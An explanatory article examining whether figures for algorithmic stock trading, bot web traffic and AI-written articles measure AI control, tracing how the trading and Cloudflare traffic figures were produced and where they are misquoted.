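# Algorithmic Trading, Bot Traffic and Machine-Written Content as Indicators of AI Control

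## What the figures are and why they are read as signs of AI control

Software now does much of the work of trading stocks, fetching web pages and writing online articles. Researchers and commentators on artificial intelligence (AI) often cite software's share of this work as a sign that control over markets, the web and public culture is passing from humans to AI.

In algorithmic trading, software decides some feature of an order, such as its timing, price, size or venue. Such trading makes up about 60–73% of US share-trading volume, according to JP Morgan and Bloomberg estimates in a 2022 survey cited by The TRADE in *Beyond the Data*. Bots are programs that send requests to websites without a person making each one. They made 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026, according to data from the internet company Cloudflare that Tom's Hardware reported in *‘Bots have now passed human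 traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments*. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, estimates that 49.9% of new English-language articles in the first quarter of 2026 were primarily AI-generated.

Each of these figures is an activity share, the fraction of counted events (trades, requests, articles) that machines carry out. A control share is the fraction of what matters about the outcomes that machines decide by their own choices and that people could not redirect without giving up too much.

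A technology's activity share can be much larger than its control share. If mobile phones carry nine calls in ten, their activity share is 90%, and a good deal of software helps connect each call. But their control share is close to zero, because a person chooses whom to ring, what to say and when to hang up. The World Economic Forum's *Why AI hasn’t taken over the financial markets. Yet* uses this comparison to argue that computers do not dominate the stock market just because they handle the trades. If phones picked whom to ring and their owners could not switch them off, their control share would be much higher, even if their activity share were still 90%.

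### The argument from activity to control

People who treat an activity share as a sign of control are relying, usually without spelling it out, on an argument like this:

1. Machines perform most of X.
2. Whoever performs most of X controls X.
3. So machines control X.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but they need quite different kinds of support.

The answer to whether machines perform most of X can change with how researchers define one unit of X, what data they find, and how they sort the units into human and machine. Public data on US share trading do not identify high-frequency trading (HFT), the fastest kind of algorithmic trading, which involves very many short-lived orders and little held overnight. To estimate it, Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, had to train models on private exchange records from 2009.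 The share attributed to bots is smaller on a broader base. Cloudflare data in FlowingData's *Bots account for almost a third of web traffic* (2025) put them at around 30% of all web traffic, though some of the gap between that and 57.5% may be growth in the months between. For writing, the result depends on the age of the pages. The Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on about 10% of a random sample of web pages in July 2026, and on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

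People who agree on a number can still give it opposite headlines. In the title announcing its estimate of about half, Graphite said that AI now writes as many articles as humans. The news site Axios covered the same data under the headline *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

More accurate counts of how much of an activity machines perform cannot settle whether they control it, because control is a question of power. Even if a perfect census found that machines execute 99% of trades, it would not show who decided what to buy, who could cancel the orders, or who could shut the programs down. A program could also have a great deal of control while performing a tiny share of the activity, for example if it approved or refused one large merger a year with no appeal.

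### The argument in use

On 5 December 2018, during a sharp fall in share prices, CNBC ran a headline citing a fund manager's view that sell-offs could be down to "machines that control 80% of the US stock market". The World Economic Forum article with the telephone comparison collects similar headlines from the previous two years, including Bloomberg's "The U.S. Stock Market Belongs to Bots" and the Wall Street Journal's "The Quants Run Wall Street Now" ("quants" are investors who trade on mathematical models). The World Economic Forum's *Has automated trading hijacked the stock market?* (February 2018) suggested that perhaps 10% of trades came from people deciding to buy or sell shares in a particular company.

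It would be a mistake to attribute the other 90% to machines. On Christmas Day 2018 the Wall Street Journal put 85% of all trading on "autopilot", a description that covered machines, models and "passive investing formulas". Passive funds hold the shares in an index in fixed proportions. Savers choose these funds, and the formula is public and simple. The investment manager Morgan objected at the time that including passive investing exaggerated the number, but added that even half of it would be frightening.

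The more basic complaint in the article with the telephone comparison was that commentators were confusing the decision to buy or sell, which is mostly human, with the execution of the trade, which is mostly algorithmic. Quantitative hedge funds, whose models do make some of the decisions, managed $932 billion at the time, or 1.3% of the world's investable shares. This is compatible with the 80% figure, which is about trading rather than money under management. But the 1.3% figure doesn't measure control either, because these funds borrow and trade often and so affect short-term prices more than their size suggests, as the article concedes.

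The 80% figure was still in use in 2026. *硅谷观察｜华尔街的隐秘革命* (2026), Lu Yuan's July article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a June day when the Nasdaq index fell 4.18% after the chipmaker Broadcom disappointed investors. Lu writes that algorithms, rather than analysts or fund managers, made the decisions to sell. Lu supports this by saying that machines and quantitative strategies contribute 80% of daily US trading, and concludes that human judgement no longer leads the market's daily moves. The article's only stated source for the figure is talk in New York hedge-fund circles. CNBC's 2018 headline gave the same figure. AI changed greatly between 2018 and 2026, so a figure that was 80% in both years is a poor gauge of its influence.

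For the web, the argument usually draws on the "dead internet theory", the idea that non-human activity dominates the internet and that real people have become scarce there. The theory has circulated on internet forums since the 2010s, and most commentators treated it as a fringe conspiracy theory. Then in July 2026 Fortune published Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026), which called the theory's central idea a measurable fact, citing Cloudflare's 57.5% and a figure of 53% from Thales, a French technology group. Osmonbekov also linked the surge in volume to control, describing it as the visible symptom of a shift that businesses can neither fully measure nor yet fully control.

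A count of page requests is weak evidence for that claim. It records visits, but does not show who wrote the pages or whether the people who used to read them have left. Machines can also make most of the visits while handling very little of the business. In the same Fortune article, the research firm PitchBook estimates that AI agents (AI systems that take a series of actions, such as browsing or buying, to complete a task) do only about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion in work that people could plausibly give them. A PitchBook analyst told Osmonbekov that agents cannot fully take part in the online economy because nobody has yet solved payments and liability for them.

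Some people now track such shares continuously on public dashboards. Dead Internet Tracker charts bot traffic from Cloudflare and the security firm Imperva, alongside monthly counts of Wikipedia editors and of questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. It also averages published estimates of the share of online content made by AI, which gives roughly 24% for 2026. Those estimates vary widely in size and in what they measure. They include 0.052% for Twitter profile pictures in 2023 and 74.2% for new web pages containing at least some AI text in 2025. According to the site, the estimates are not directly comparable and the average is only a rough signal of the trend. *Tracking AI Influence* is more openly about power. It presents its metrics as indicators of AI's influence over important functions of society and identifies gradual disempowerment as the underlying concern.

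### Why anyone wants such a measure

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy, culture and government serve human interests partly because they depend on human labour and thought, and that people's influence over them would weaken as that dependence decreased.

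People would presumably notice a sudden AI takeover, but they might not notice a slow loss of control, particularly if the economy kept growing, so someone would have to measure how far it had gone. Kulveit and colleagues list estimating the degree of disempowerment as part of the work that the risk calls for. Nobody measures control directly, but exchanges record trades, network companies log requests, and public archives store millions of dated web pages that anyone can run through a detector (software that estimates whether AI wrote a text). These counts already exist, are updated often, and come as a single percentage, so people end up using them in place of a measure of how much control AI has.

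In January 2025, years after algorithms had come to handle most US share trading, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that people had so far delegated only "some small amount of choices" to automated systems for product recommendation, trading and logistics. They added that individual humans still guide most economic activity. This is consistent with the trading figures only if carrying out most trades is different from making most of the choices that count. So some of the researchers most worried about a gradual loss of control do not think a high share of automated activity shows that it has already happened. They could still see a high share as an early warning, because they expect competition to push firms into handing real authority to AI systems, and a task that machines already carry out may be an easy place to start.

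### Automated does not mean AI

The argument above is that machines are in control. Headline writers often go further and claim that AI is in control. That claim needs separate evidence, because most trading algorithms and web bots are simple programs.

A stop-loss rule is a good example from trading. The owner of a share, or of a contract on a share index, sets a price in advance, and the program sells if the market falls that far. The rule involves no learning or prediction, but it can still do damage when many programs sell together. AFP's *Spotlight on role of automated trading* (2018), from the same month as the CNBC headline, quotes a co-founder of the research firm Bridgeton, who said that when trading programs of similar design hit their stop-loss levels at about the same time, their selling adds significant pressure at the start of a fall. This is a reasonable concern about machines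 in markets, but it would also have been reasonable decades ago.

Hedge funds and investment banks have used quantitative strategies for decades, as the IMF's *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024) notes. But Diaby and Lim, in *Analyzing the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Capital Market Activities*, an account of the IMF's research that year, call the use of AI in these markets "relatively nascent". Lu, by contrast, claims that the machines behind the 80% essentially all run on reinforcement learning, an AI technique in which a program learns by trial and reward. Lu makes this claim after a conversation with a neuroscience researcher and gives no data for it, and it is hard to reconcile with the IMF's account.

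The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025) explains that US federal law defines AI broadly, as machine-based systems whose "predictions, recommendations or decisions" affect real or virtual surroundings. Read loosely, that could include a stop-loss rule. The Congressional Research Service also describes "AI washing", in which companies overstate their use of AI to attract investors, and notes that the US markets regulator has brought several enforcement actions over it. In everyday use, AI now mostly means software that learns its behaviour from training data, as chatbots do, rather than following rules that a programmer wrote. By that standard, figures for algorithms' share of activity should not be quoted as AI's share.

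Web traffic data give a rough measure of how much bot activity involves AI. Bots also include search engine indexers, health checkers that test whether a site is still up, and scripts that try stolen passwords or post spam, all of which existed long before chatbots. VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* reports that, in Cloudflare's review of 2025, AI bots averaged 4.2% of page requests that year. Non-AI bots alone made more page requests than humans at the start of the year. By June 2026, AI crawlers, which collect pages for AI companies, made up a substantial minority of verified bot traffic, at 20.3%, according to Cloudflare figures compiled by the marketing blog Digital Applied (2026).

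Articles are the exception because Graphite's estimate relies on detectors specifically for text from AI models. Its machine share is therefore an AI share, subject to the detectors' errors. It is still uncertain how much a person contributed to each article, from choosing the topic to deciding to publish.

AI accounts for a growing share of the other two figures, so dismissing them as old-fashioned automation is likely to become less convincing. In October 2025 the president of the New York Stock Exchange said that AI trading was fuelling a surge to 1.2 trillion messages, according to a headline on Fortune's *High Frequency Trading* page. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said agents were the reason bot traffic had overtaken human traffic, which he had not expected until 2027. Osmonbekov reports that the security firm HUMAN measured a 7,851% increase in one year in traffic from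 agents that click links and fill in forms. In the same data, however, crawlers that only fetch and copy pages to train AI models still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic.

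## Working out how much stock trading is algorithmic

Published figures for the machine share of US stock trading run from about 40% to 85%. Much of the spread comes from what people choose to count, because "algorithmic" can cover at least four kinds of trading:

- **HFT firms.** These companies trade with their own money. Many are market makers, which continuously offer to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices.
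- **Banks' fast trading.** Some investment banks use the same techniques as HFT firms, alongside slower trading for clients.
- **Investors' orders that software slices up.** A pension fund that has decided to buy a million shares may hand the order to a program, which splits it into small pieces so that the purchase doesn't push up the price.
- **Index and rule-based funds.** A formula or model determines what these funds buy, whether a person or a program then places the order.

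EU law defines algorithmic trading by how an order is handled, rather than how the investment was chosen. *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021), by the EU's securities markets regulator, ESMA, explains that a trade isn't algorithmic if software only alerts a trader to an opportunity and the execution isn't algorithmic. So an order that software splits into smaller ones counts even if a fund manager chose the share, while an index fund's purchase may not count if a person handles the order.

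The common US figures use different definitions. "About half" normally refers to high-frequency trading (HFT), including fast trading by banks and hedge funds. Figures of 60–75% referred to HFT in 2009, but writers now often apply them to all algorithmic trading. Figures of 80% or more are hard to reach without counting index funds, as the Wall Street Journal's 85% did.

### Where the US figures come from

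The best-known official figure comes from the *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), in which the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), asked for public comment on how the stock market worked. The release put high-frequency trading (HFT) at typically 50% of total volume or higher, citing two 2009 news articles rather than the SEC's own measurements. Reuters gave 60%, and the Wall Street Journal gave more than half. The SEC also warned that HFT had no clear definition, which might be one reason estimates varied so widely. At a public roundtable in June 2010, the SEC said more cautiously that "some believe" HFT makes up 50% or more.

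The often repeated 73% comes from TABB Group, a financial consultancy. *High-frequency trading under scrutiny* (Mackenzie, July 2009) reported TABB's estimate that high-frequency trading made up as much as 73% of daily US share volume, up from 30% in 2005. Within two months, TABB had cut the estimate to 70%. TABB conceded in its press release (Mondo Visione, *New TABB Group Research On US Equity High-Frequency Trading*, 2009) that "definitional ambiguities and a lack of empirical evidence" left the exact share open to debate.

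In October 2009 TABB published a third number, 61% of share volume. The blog post *What Percentage of U.S. Equity Trades Are High Frequency Trades* (2010) quotes TABB's research director, Adam Sussman, on how the firm arrived at it. TABB had been collecting trading data from 115 head traders at US institutions since 2006, and it scaled this data up to cover all institutions. It estimated individuals' trading from retail and government figures, and market making from exchange data. It then discussed the method with several HFT firms. Sussman called HFT "an industry that will never reveal its true number". The estimate is based partly on data, but much of that data describes other kinds of trader.

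Other consultancies' estimates for roughly the same period differed. Aite Group's *New World Order* (2009) gave more than 60%. Celent estimated 42% for the last quarter of 2009, based on assumptions about how widely hedge funds, trading firms and market makers had adopted fast strategies. An analyst at Woodbine put HFT at about 40% and all electronic trading at up to 70%. A figure of 70% from 2009–10 could therefore refer to HFT alone or to all electronic trading, depending on the source.

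TABB's estimate fell to 56% for 2010 and later to 51%, but people kept citing the older numbers. The Chicago Fed's *Controlling risk in a lightning-speed trading environment* (2010) repeated "an estimated 70 percent", which gave the number the backing of a central bank. Brattle (2011), an economic consultancy's newsletter, gave "over 70 percent" as the current share in the same passage as TABB's 56%. WatersTechnology's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself* cites 51% from the New York Times on a Monday and 70% from The Australian the next day. Skinner (2010) found that Wikipedia had wrongly credited the 73% figure to Aite.

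The TRADE credits JP Morgan and Bloomberg with a range of 60–73% for algorithmic trading. The upper end matches TABB's 2009 estimate for HFT. This may be a coincidence, but algorithmic trading is a much broader category than HFT, so if both figures were right, the algorithmic share in 2022 would have been no higher than the share of HFT alone in 2009. It's reasonable to suspect that the 73% is the old HFT estimate, mislabelled as algorithmic trading.

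Undated web pages make this worse by crediting such numbers to regulators. Dom Alberto's *algorithmic and high frequency trading* gives the same 60–73% and attributes it, without a reference, to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers. The page also refers to an SEC report of April 2026 while calling Gary Gensler the SEC's chairman, a post he left in January 2025. A regulator's name on such a page is no evidence that the regulator produced the number. SEC staff did publish a report on algorithmic trading in 2020. They called the use of algorithms "pervasive in today's markets", in a passage quoted in Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Report on Algorithmic Trading*. That description is less precise than 73% but much easier to defend.

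A separate set of figures comes from a June 2017 client note by Marko Kolanovic, an analyst at JPMorgan. According to the note, as quoted by Zerohedge, passive and quantitative investors held about 60% of equity assets, up from less than 30% a decade earlier. Kolanovic estimated that only about 10% of trading volume came from "fundamental discretionary traders", meaning people who pick shares by judging individual companies. This category excludes people who choose index funds. *Why the US Stock Market Is Looking Like 1999* (Low, 2017) reposts a Bloomberg report that distinguishes assets from volume. Markets Media's *JPM* (2017) omits the word "assets", which makes the 60% look like a share of trading too.

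The 80% figure has the weakest sourcing, because it can't be traced to a count of trades through either CNBC's fund manager or Lu's hedge-fund talk.

Exchange records are better evidence than any of these estimates. Nasdaq identified 26 firms that mainly did HFT. It marked their trades in 120 stocks for 2008, 2009 and one week of 2010. Brogaard (2010) found from these records that the 26 firms took part in 68.5% of trading by dollar value, and estimated 77% for the US market as a whole (*High Frequency Trading and Its Impact on Market Quality*). The records leave out banks' HFT desks, small HFT firms and trades in the opening and closing auctions. The companies in the sample are also larger than listed companies generally, with an average market value of $17.6 billion against $3.4 billion, and HFT firms trade more in big companies.

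### Every trade has two sides

Brogaard's 68.5% and the SEC's "50% or higher" may be closer than they look. Each trade has a buyer and a seller, so the share of HFT firms can be measured in two ways. One is the fraction of all purchases and sales that HFT firms made. The other is the fraction of trades in which an HFT firm was the buyer, the seller or both. Brogaard used the second measure, weighting trades by their value.

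Suppose HFT firms account for a fraction *p* of all sides, and buyers and sellers meet at random. A trade involves no HFT firm only if both sides belong to someone else, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)². The share of trades involving at least one HFT firm is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)²

If *p* is one half, this comes to 1 − 0.5² = 75%. So "HFT is half of trading" and "three-quarters of trades involve HFT" can both be true of the same market on the same day. The rest of the traders, who make the other half of purchases and sales, are also involved in 75% of trades.

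If HFT firms are on half of all sides, they could be involved in as little as 50% of trading, if they trade only with each other, or as much as 100%, if they never do. Brogaard found that they traded with each other less often than chance would predict. The 26 firms' share of sides should therefore lie between about 34% (half of 68.5%), which assumes they never traded with each other, and about 44% (1 − √0.315), which assumes random pairing. On the same arithmetic, other traders took part in at least 80% of trading by value. Trades between one of the 26 firms and another trader count towards both this figure and the 68.5%.

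TABB's figures of 70% and 61% also seem to differ because the first counts trades and the second counts each side of a trade separately. Sussman told readers of the 61% figure to count each day's shares twice. But if buyers and sellers were paired at random, HFT firms with 61% of the sides would take part in 85% of trades, well above 70%. Either HFT firms traded with one another unusually often, which Brogaard's data contradict, or the two figures also differ in some other way.

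The two-sides problem also explains how individual investors can have a large share of a market that algorithms supposedly dominate. *Retail Trading Insights in Equities and Options* (2025), by the US stock exchange MEMX, estimates that individuals account for 30–37% of daily share volume. Most of their orders go to wholesalers, which are trading firms that fill them away from the exchanges. Wholesalers handled 34% of US volume in June 2025, up from 27% in January 2024.

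When an individual buys ten shares from a wholesaler whose software set the price, the trade can count towards both the retail share and the algorithmic share. Because these categories overlap, subtracting the 37% retail share from 100% does not give the share of machine trading, and subtracting the 73% algorithmic share does not show that people account for only 27%.

If a professional firm is on the other side of nearly all retail trades, individuals make perhaps 15–19% of all purchases and sales. That is the better number to compare with TABB's breakdown for 2010, which gave individuals 11%, institutions 17%, hedge funds 15% and HFT 56%. With a small remainder for banks, those shares add up to 100%, so TABB presumably assigned each side of a trade to one kind of trader. The retail share seems to have grown since then, but by much less than a jump from 11% to 37%.

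Trade size is no longer a good way to tell individuals from machines. Odd-lot trades, typically of fewer than 100 shares, rose from 57% of US trades in January 2023 to 66% in August 2025. MEMX warns against treating this as growth in trading by individuals, because professionals' algorithms also trade in odd lots, and because people buy fewer shares per trade when prices are high.

Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *U.S. equity market trends 2025* draws on interviews with 253 North American traders on the "buy side", meaning fund managers and others who invest money rather than make markets. These traders put nearly 40% of their trading through algorithms and expected the share to grow. Thirty-six percent of trading desks used "algo wheels", which automatically share out orders among brokers' algorithms.

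Nearly 40% seems low compared with the usual headlines, given that these are large professional investors with strong reasons to automate. But the figure excludes HFT firms and market makers, and it covers only how investors sent their orders. A human broker who received an order may still have used an algorithm to execute it, so the other 60% was not necessarily traded by hand.

### One month of European trading, counted six ways

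*High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014), a study for ESMA, is the clearest test of how much definitions matter. It measured HFT by two methods and in three units, using the same trading records throughout. The records covered 100 stocks from nine countries on 12 trading venues in May 2013, and contained about 10.5 million trades and 456 million messages, such as new, changed and cancelled orders.

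One method was to class a firm as HFT if HFT was its main business. The researchers judged this from firms' websites, press articles and industry events, and sometimes by talking to supervisors. Of the 394 groups of firms, 20 qualified. They counted all trading by those 20 groups as HFT, including any slow trading, and none of the trading by other groups.

The other method used the lifetime of orders, meaning how long an order lasts before the firm changes or cancels it. If the fastest 10% of a firm's changes and cancellations in a stock came within 100 milliseconds, the researchers counted all of the firm's trading in that stock as HFT.

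| HFT as a share of | By type of firm | By lifetime of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% |

The highest figure is more than three times the lowest, with no change in the market at all.

The choice of unit matters because HFT firms make smaller trades than other traders and send more orders for each trade. Market makers have to keep updating their prices, and the SEC noted in 2010 that market making can involve cancelling 90% or more of orders, so a count of orders includes many offers that nobody accepted. Value traded is the more useful unit for most questions about who is buying and selling, while the number of orders is a better guide to the load on an exchange's computers.

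The choice of method matters mainly because of the investment banks, which accounted for 61% of value traded. Of the 43% classed as high-frequency trading, 22 points came from the banks, 19 from HFT firms and 2 from everyone else. Counting only the HFT firms leaves out the banks' 22 points. The fastest quarter of the banks could change or cancel orders more quickly than the median HFT firm.

Bouveret and colleagues treat 24% as a lower bound and 43% as a likely upper bound. The upper figure is probably too high because, when a bank has a fast desk trading a stock, the lifetime method also counts the bank's slow client orders in that stock. In the auctions held at set times of day, HFT firms accounted for only 3% of the value traded, but the lifetime method classed 32% of it as HFT.

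Even the upper bound depends on the time limit used to define "fast". With a limit of 50 milliseconds, HFT came to 37% of value traded, and with 500 milliseconds it came to 60%. Firms that rented space for their servers next to the exchange's own accounted for about 75% of value traded, but the researchers rejected this as a measure of HFT because brokers also rent such space to serve their clients.

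HFT's share of trading also varied across Europe. Measured by type of firm, it was 8% of value traded on the Irish Stock Exchange and 40% on BATS and Chi-X, two newer venues. On the Spanish exchange it was zero by this measure, because no HFT firm was a direct member, but 32% by the lifetime method. HFT was also more common in the shares of larger companies. A figure from one exchange or a few famous stocks may not represent the rest of the market.

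### More recent European figures

ESMA's 2021 review puts HFT higher, at around 60% of share volume in 2018 and 2019. Its data came from 52 trading venues in 24 countries, a much wider coverage than the 2014 study's. But this doesn't show that HFT grew from 24% or 43% to 60%, because the definition had changed too. EU law now had its own test, which banks can meet as easily as specialist firms. A firm's trading is HFT if it uses infrastructure designed to cut delays, its system handles individual orders without human intervention, and it sends an average of at least two messages a second in one instrument or four a second across all instruments on a venue.

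The review also shows that figures for shares are a poor guide to other markets. Non-algorithmic trading made up around 70% of derivatives trading at the end of 2019, and there was hardly any HFT in bonds. Bond trading was almost entirely non-algorithmic until mid-2019, but slower algorithms accounted for about 80% of it in the third quarter. Such an abrupt change could be due to reporting or a few large venues as much as to a new way of trading bonds.

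Counting firms gives yet another figure. On the largest venues, typically 42–60% of members had notified regulators that they used algorithmic trading. This is an imperfect measure of how widespread the practice is, because a firm that occasionally runs one algorithm counts the same as a firm that trades only by algorithm.

In April 2026 ESMA (2026) published newer data on European share trading, covering 2022 to 2025. Its announcement breaks trading down by mechanism but gives no share for algorithms or HFT. Trading on exchanges' order books stayed at around 75–80% of volume, while continuous trading at publicly displayed prices declined. Some trading moved to closing auctions, whose share rose from 18% to 19.3% over the period, according to The TRADE's *ESMA launches call for evidence*. If HFT firms still avoid auctions as they did in 2013, that shift would slightly reduce their share of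 total trading, but confirming this would require data on the traders themselves.

### A checklist for reading a trading figure

1. **Who is in the count?** Look for HFT firms, banks' fast trading, sliced orders and index funds. If the source only says "machines" or "algorithms", the number can't be compared with any other.
2. **What is the unit?** Value traded, shares, trades, orders and assets under management give different answers.
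3. **One side or either side?** "Made 50% of purchases and sales" and "took part in 75% of trades" may describe the same activity.
4. **Which market, and when?** Use the date of the data, which may be much older than the article, and check whether the figure covers a whole country or one exchange.
5. **Did anyone count?** Follow the number back to its first appearance. Trading records with marked firms are the best evidence, a survey comes next, and a remark by a fund manager is not a measurement.

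## Working out how much web traffic comes from bots

Companies that publish figures on bots' share of web traffic have to infer which requests came from people. Websites usually have no record of who sent each request, whereas stock exchanges know which member firm sent each order, even if the public doesn't. A page request contains the page's address and some details about the sender's software, and the sender can make those details up.

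Many of the most quoted figures come from Cloudflare, whose network sits between visitors and millions of websites, speeding up delivery and blocking attacks. In its review of the year, Cloudflare (2025) reported that the network handled over 81 million requests per second on average. This sample is enormous, but it excludes sites that don't use Cloudflare.

### How a request gets its label

Some bots identify themselves. Google's crawler, for example, puts the name Googlebot in its requests. Any program can use that name, so Cloudflare also checks whether the request came from one of the bot operator's known internet addresses or carries a cryptographic signature. Cloudflare calls bots that pass and meet some further requirements "verified bots".

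Most bots don't register, so Cloudflare also scores requests from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human). Cloudflare's *Bot scores* describes several checks behind the score, though which of them run depends on what the customer pays for:

- Software compares each request with a database of fingerprints, which are combinations of technical details that known bots leave behind. A clear match scores 1.
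- A machine-learning model estimates the probability that the visitor is human from the request's details, browser signals and behaviour during the visit. It produces most scores from 2 to 99.
- A small invisible script looks for headless browsers, which are browsers that software operates without a visible window.
- An optional check looks for requests that differ from the site's normal traffic.

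A cookie also links a visitor's requests, so a single odd request is less likely to get a person labelled as a bot.

Radar, Cloudflare's public dashboard, then reduces the score to two classes. According to Cloudflare's *Bot classes*, requests that score below 30 count as bots, and those that score 30 or more count as human. There is no "unsure" class, so Radar treats a request that scores 31 the same as one that scores 99.

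Detection systems sometimes mistake bots for people and people for bots. Pope's *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, a Cloudflare post from the end of August 2026, describes attackers who route requests through large numbers of home internet connections, so that each request comes from a different address and looks like a new visitor. Bots also imitate popular browsers. In Cloudflare data compiled by TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), 78.6% of bot traffic was presented as coming from Chrome, compared with 68.3% of human traffic. Cloudflare's customers also sometimes report that its system has scored real visitors as bots.

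Pope writes that customers can tolerate the occasional missed bot, but that turning away a real visitor is a more serious failure. This gives Cloudflare a reason to treat doubtful requests as human, so its estimate of the bot share is probably more likely to be too low than too high. It's hard to be sure, because Pope mentions precision (the fraction of flagged requests that are bots) and recall (the fraction of bot requests that the system flags) but gives no figure for either.

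Some arithmetic shows how much the errors could matter. Suppose bots really send a fraction *p* of requests, the system flags a fraction *r* of those, and it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of human requests. Then:

measured bot share = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

If the system catches 90% of bot requests and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, a measured share of 57.5% means a true share of about 63%. If it catches 98% and wrongly flags 10%, the true share is about 54%. These error rates are made up, but they suggest that a lead of this size is fairly robust to detection errors. Even if Cloudflare caught every bot, it would have to mislabel more than 15% of human requests for the true majority of requests to be human.

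Even with better detection, it would still be unclear whether to count requests from AI assistants as bot traffic. When a chatbot fetches a page to answer someone's question, a program is requesting the page on a person's behalf. Cloudflare counts recognised assistants as bots, but it doesn't recognise all of them. Its *Changelog* warns customers who monitor logins that requests from unrecognised assistants look like ordinary traffic.

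### Web pages or all requests?

On 3 June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince, announced that bots had overtaken people in web traffic. Cloudflare's Radar dashboard was then showing 57.5% bots and 42.5% humans. NBC News recorded 57.4%, according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026). The decimals mean little because the share fluctuates. Thubron, in *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet*, saw about 56% on the same dashboard, and as much as 62% within the previous week.

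All these figures are for HTML requests, meaning requests for a web page itself. Bots made most of these requests, but their share in June was 34.8% when Radar counted every type of content, as TechnologyChecker reports.

The two settings differ so much because people's devices request many things besides pages. When someone opens a news article, the browser requests the page and then its images, fonts and scripts. A bot that collects only text can stop after the page. Suppose a person and a bot each open one article, and the person's browser makes 20 requests while the bot makes one. The bot has sent half of the HTML requests but only 1 in 21 of all requests, or about 5%.

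The real difference is smaller than in this example. From Cloudflare's two June shares, it is possible to work out how many requests of all kinds people made for each HTML request, relative to bots:

(65.2 ÷ 34.8) ÷ (42.5 ÷ 57.5) ≈ 2.5

Part of this comes from phone apps, which fetch data without requesting a web page at all.

HTML requests are the better measure for a publisher who wants to know what share of page visits could be from readers, while all requests better describe activity across Cloudflare's network. People often quote one as if it were the other. The Washington Times (2026) described the HTML figure as a share of "all Internet traffic". Al, in *There are now more bots than humans on the internet*, presented the human share of all requests as 65% of "total web activity", including streaming and scrolling through social media.

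Mixing the two can also create a false trend. FlowingData's *Bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026) compared Prince's announcement with a figure of 30% from nine months earlier and asked whether bots would reach 90% the next year. The 30% was for all content, and the comparable June figure was about 35%. Bots had therefore gained about five percentage points, and most of the apparent jump to 57.5% came from changing the denominator.

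Traffic can also be measured by bandwidth (the amount of data sent) or by time spent. A count of requests gives a tiny icon the same weight as a long video, whereas bandwidth gives the video far more. Measuring time spent would raise people's share even more. If people spent an average of one minute on each page and bots spent one second, bots with 57.5% of HTML requests would account for only about 2% of the time.

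Weighting traffic by the resources it uses can also raise the bot share. Tech Times reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that bots made about 35% of page views but about 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic. (The similarity to Cloudflare's 35% is a coincidence.) Relative to their page views, bots generated about 3.4 times as much resource-intensive traffic as people did. A likely reason is that sites keep copies of popular pages ready to send, while bots also collect obscure pages that the main servers have to supply. Wikimedia also said that the bandwidth it used for multimedia had risen 50% since January 2024, and attributed this to bots gathering training data.

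### Was June 2026 the first crossover?

Prince wrote that bots had passed human traffic "for the first time in the Internet's history". Cloudflare's own figures for 2025 contradict this.

In its review of 2025, Cloudflare split HTML requests between humans, Googlebot, other AI bots and "non-AI" bots. Non-AI bots made half of the requests at the start of the year, seven percentage points more than humans. Their lead reached 25 points in the first days of June but then shrank, and from 11 September humans were sometimes ahead. By 2 December, humans made 47% of requests and non-AI bots 44%.

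Humans appear to lead in that comparison only because it leaves out Googlebot and the AI bots, which sent the other 9% of traffic. Bots of all kinds together sent 53%. For the full year, PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic as internet grows 19%* gives a human share of 43.5%.

| HTML requests | Humans | Bots of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 43% | 57% |
| First days of June 2025 | at most 37.5% | at least 62.5% |
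| Average for 2025 | 43.5% | 56.5% |
| 2 December 2025 | 47% | 53% |
| Early June 2026 | 42.5% | 57.5% |

The June 2025 row follows from non-AI bots' 25-point lead over humans. If there were no other bots, humans would have had 37.5%, and any Googlebot or AI traffic makes their share smaller.

Bots had a larger share of HTML requests at their 2025 peak than when Prince announced the crossover a year later, and their average share for 2025 was only one point lower than at his announcement. People may have regained the majority for some days between September 2025 and June 2026, in which case bots did overtake them again, but not for the first time. Prince also wasn't the first to announce a bot majority. Weiss (2026), in *The Great Divergence*, a report styled as Cloudflare's but not hosted on Cloudflare's website, had already declared a first bot majority of HTML requests in March.

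Cloudflare has announced no change to how it classifies requests that would make December 2025 and June 2026 incomparable. Its *Changelog* (2026) for its bot products lists a new default machine-learning model on 8 May 2025 and a minor scoring change six days later, but no further change to scoring up to July 2026. Its *Changelog* for Radar lists no change to how it distinguishes bots from humans up to May 2026.

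This doesn't rule out an unannounced change, and the annual review might have used a different cut-off from Radar's. The new model arrived in May 2025, less than four weeks before that year's peak, so it could have caused some of the increase by catching more bots. It can't have caused the majority at the start of the year, which came four months before it.

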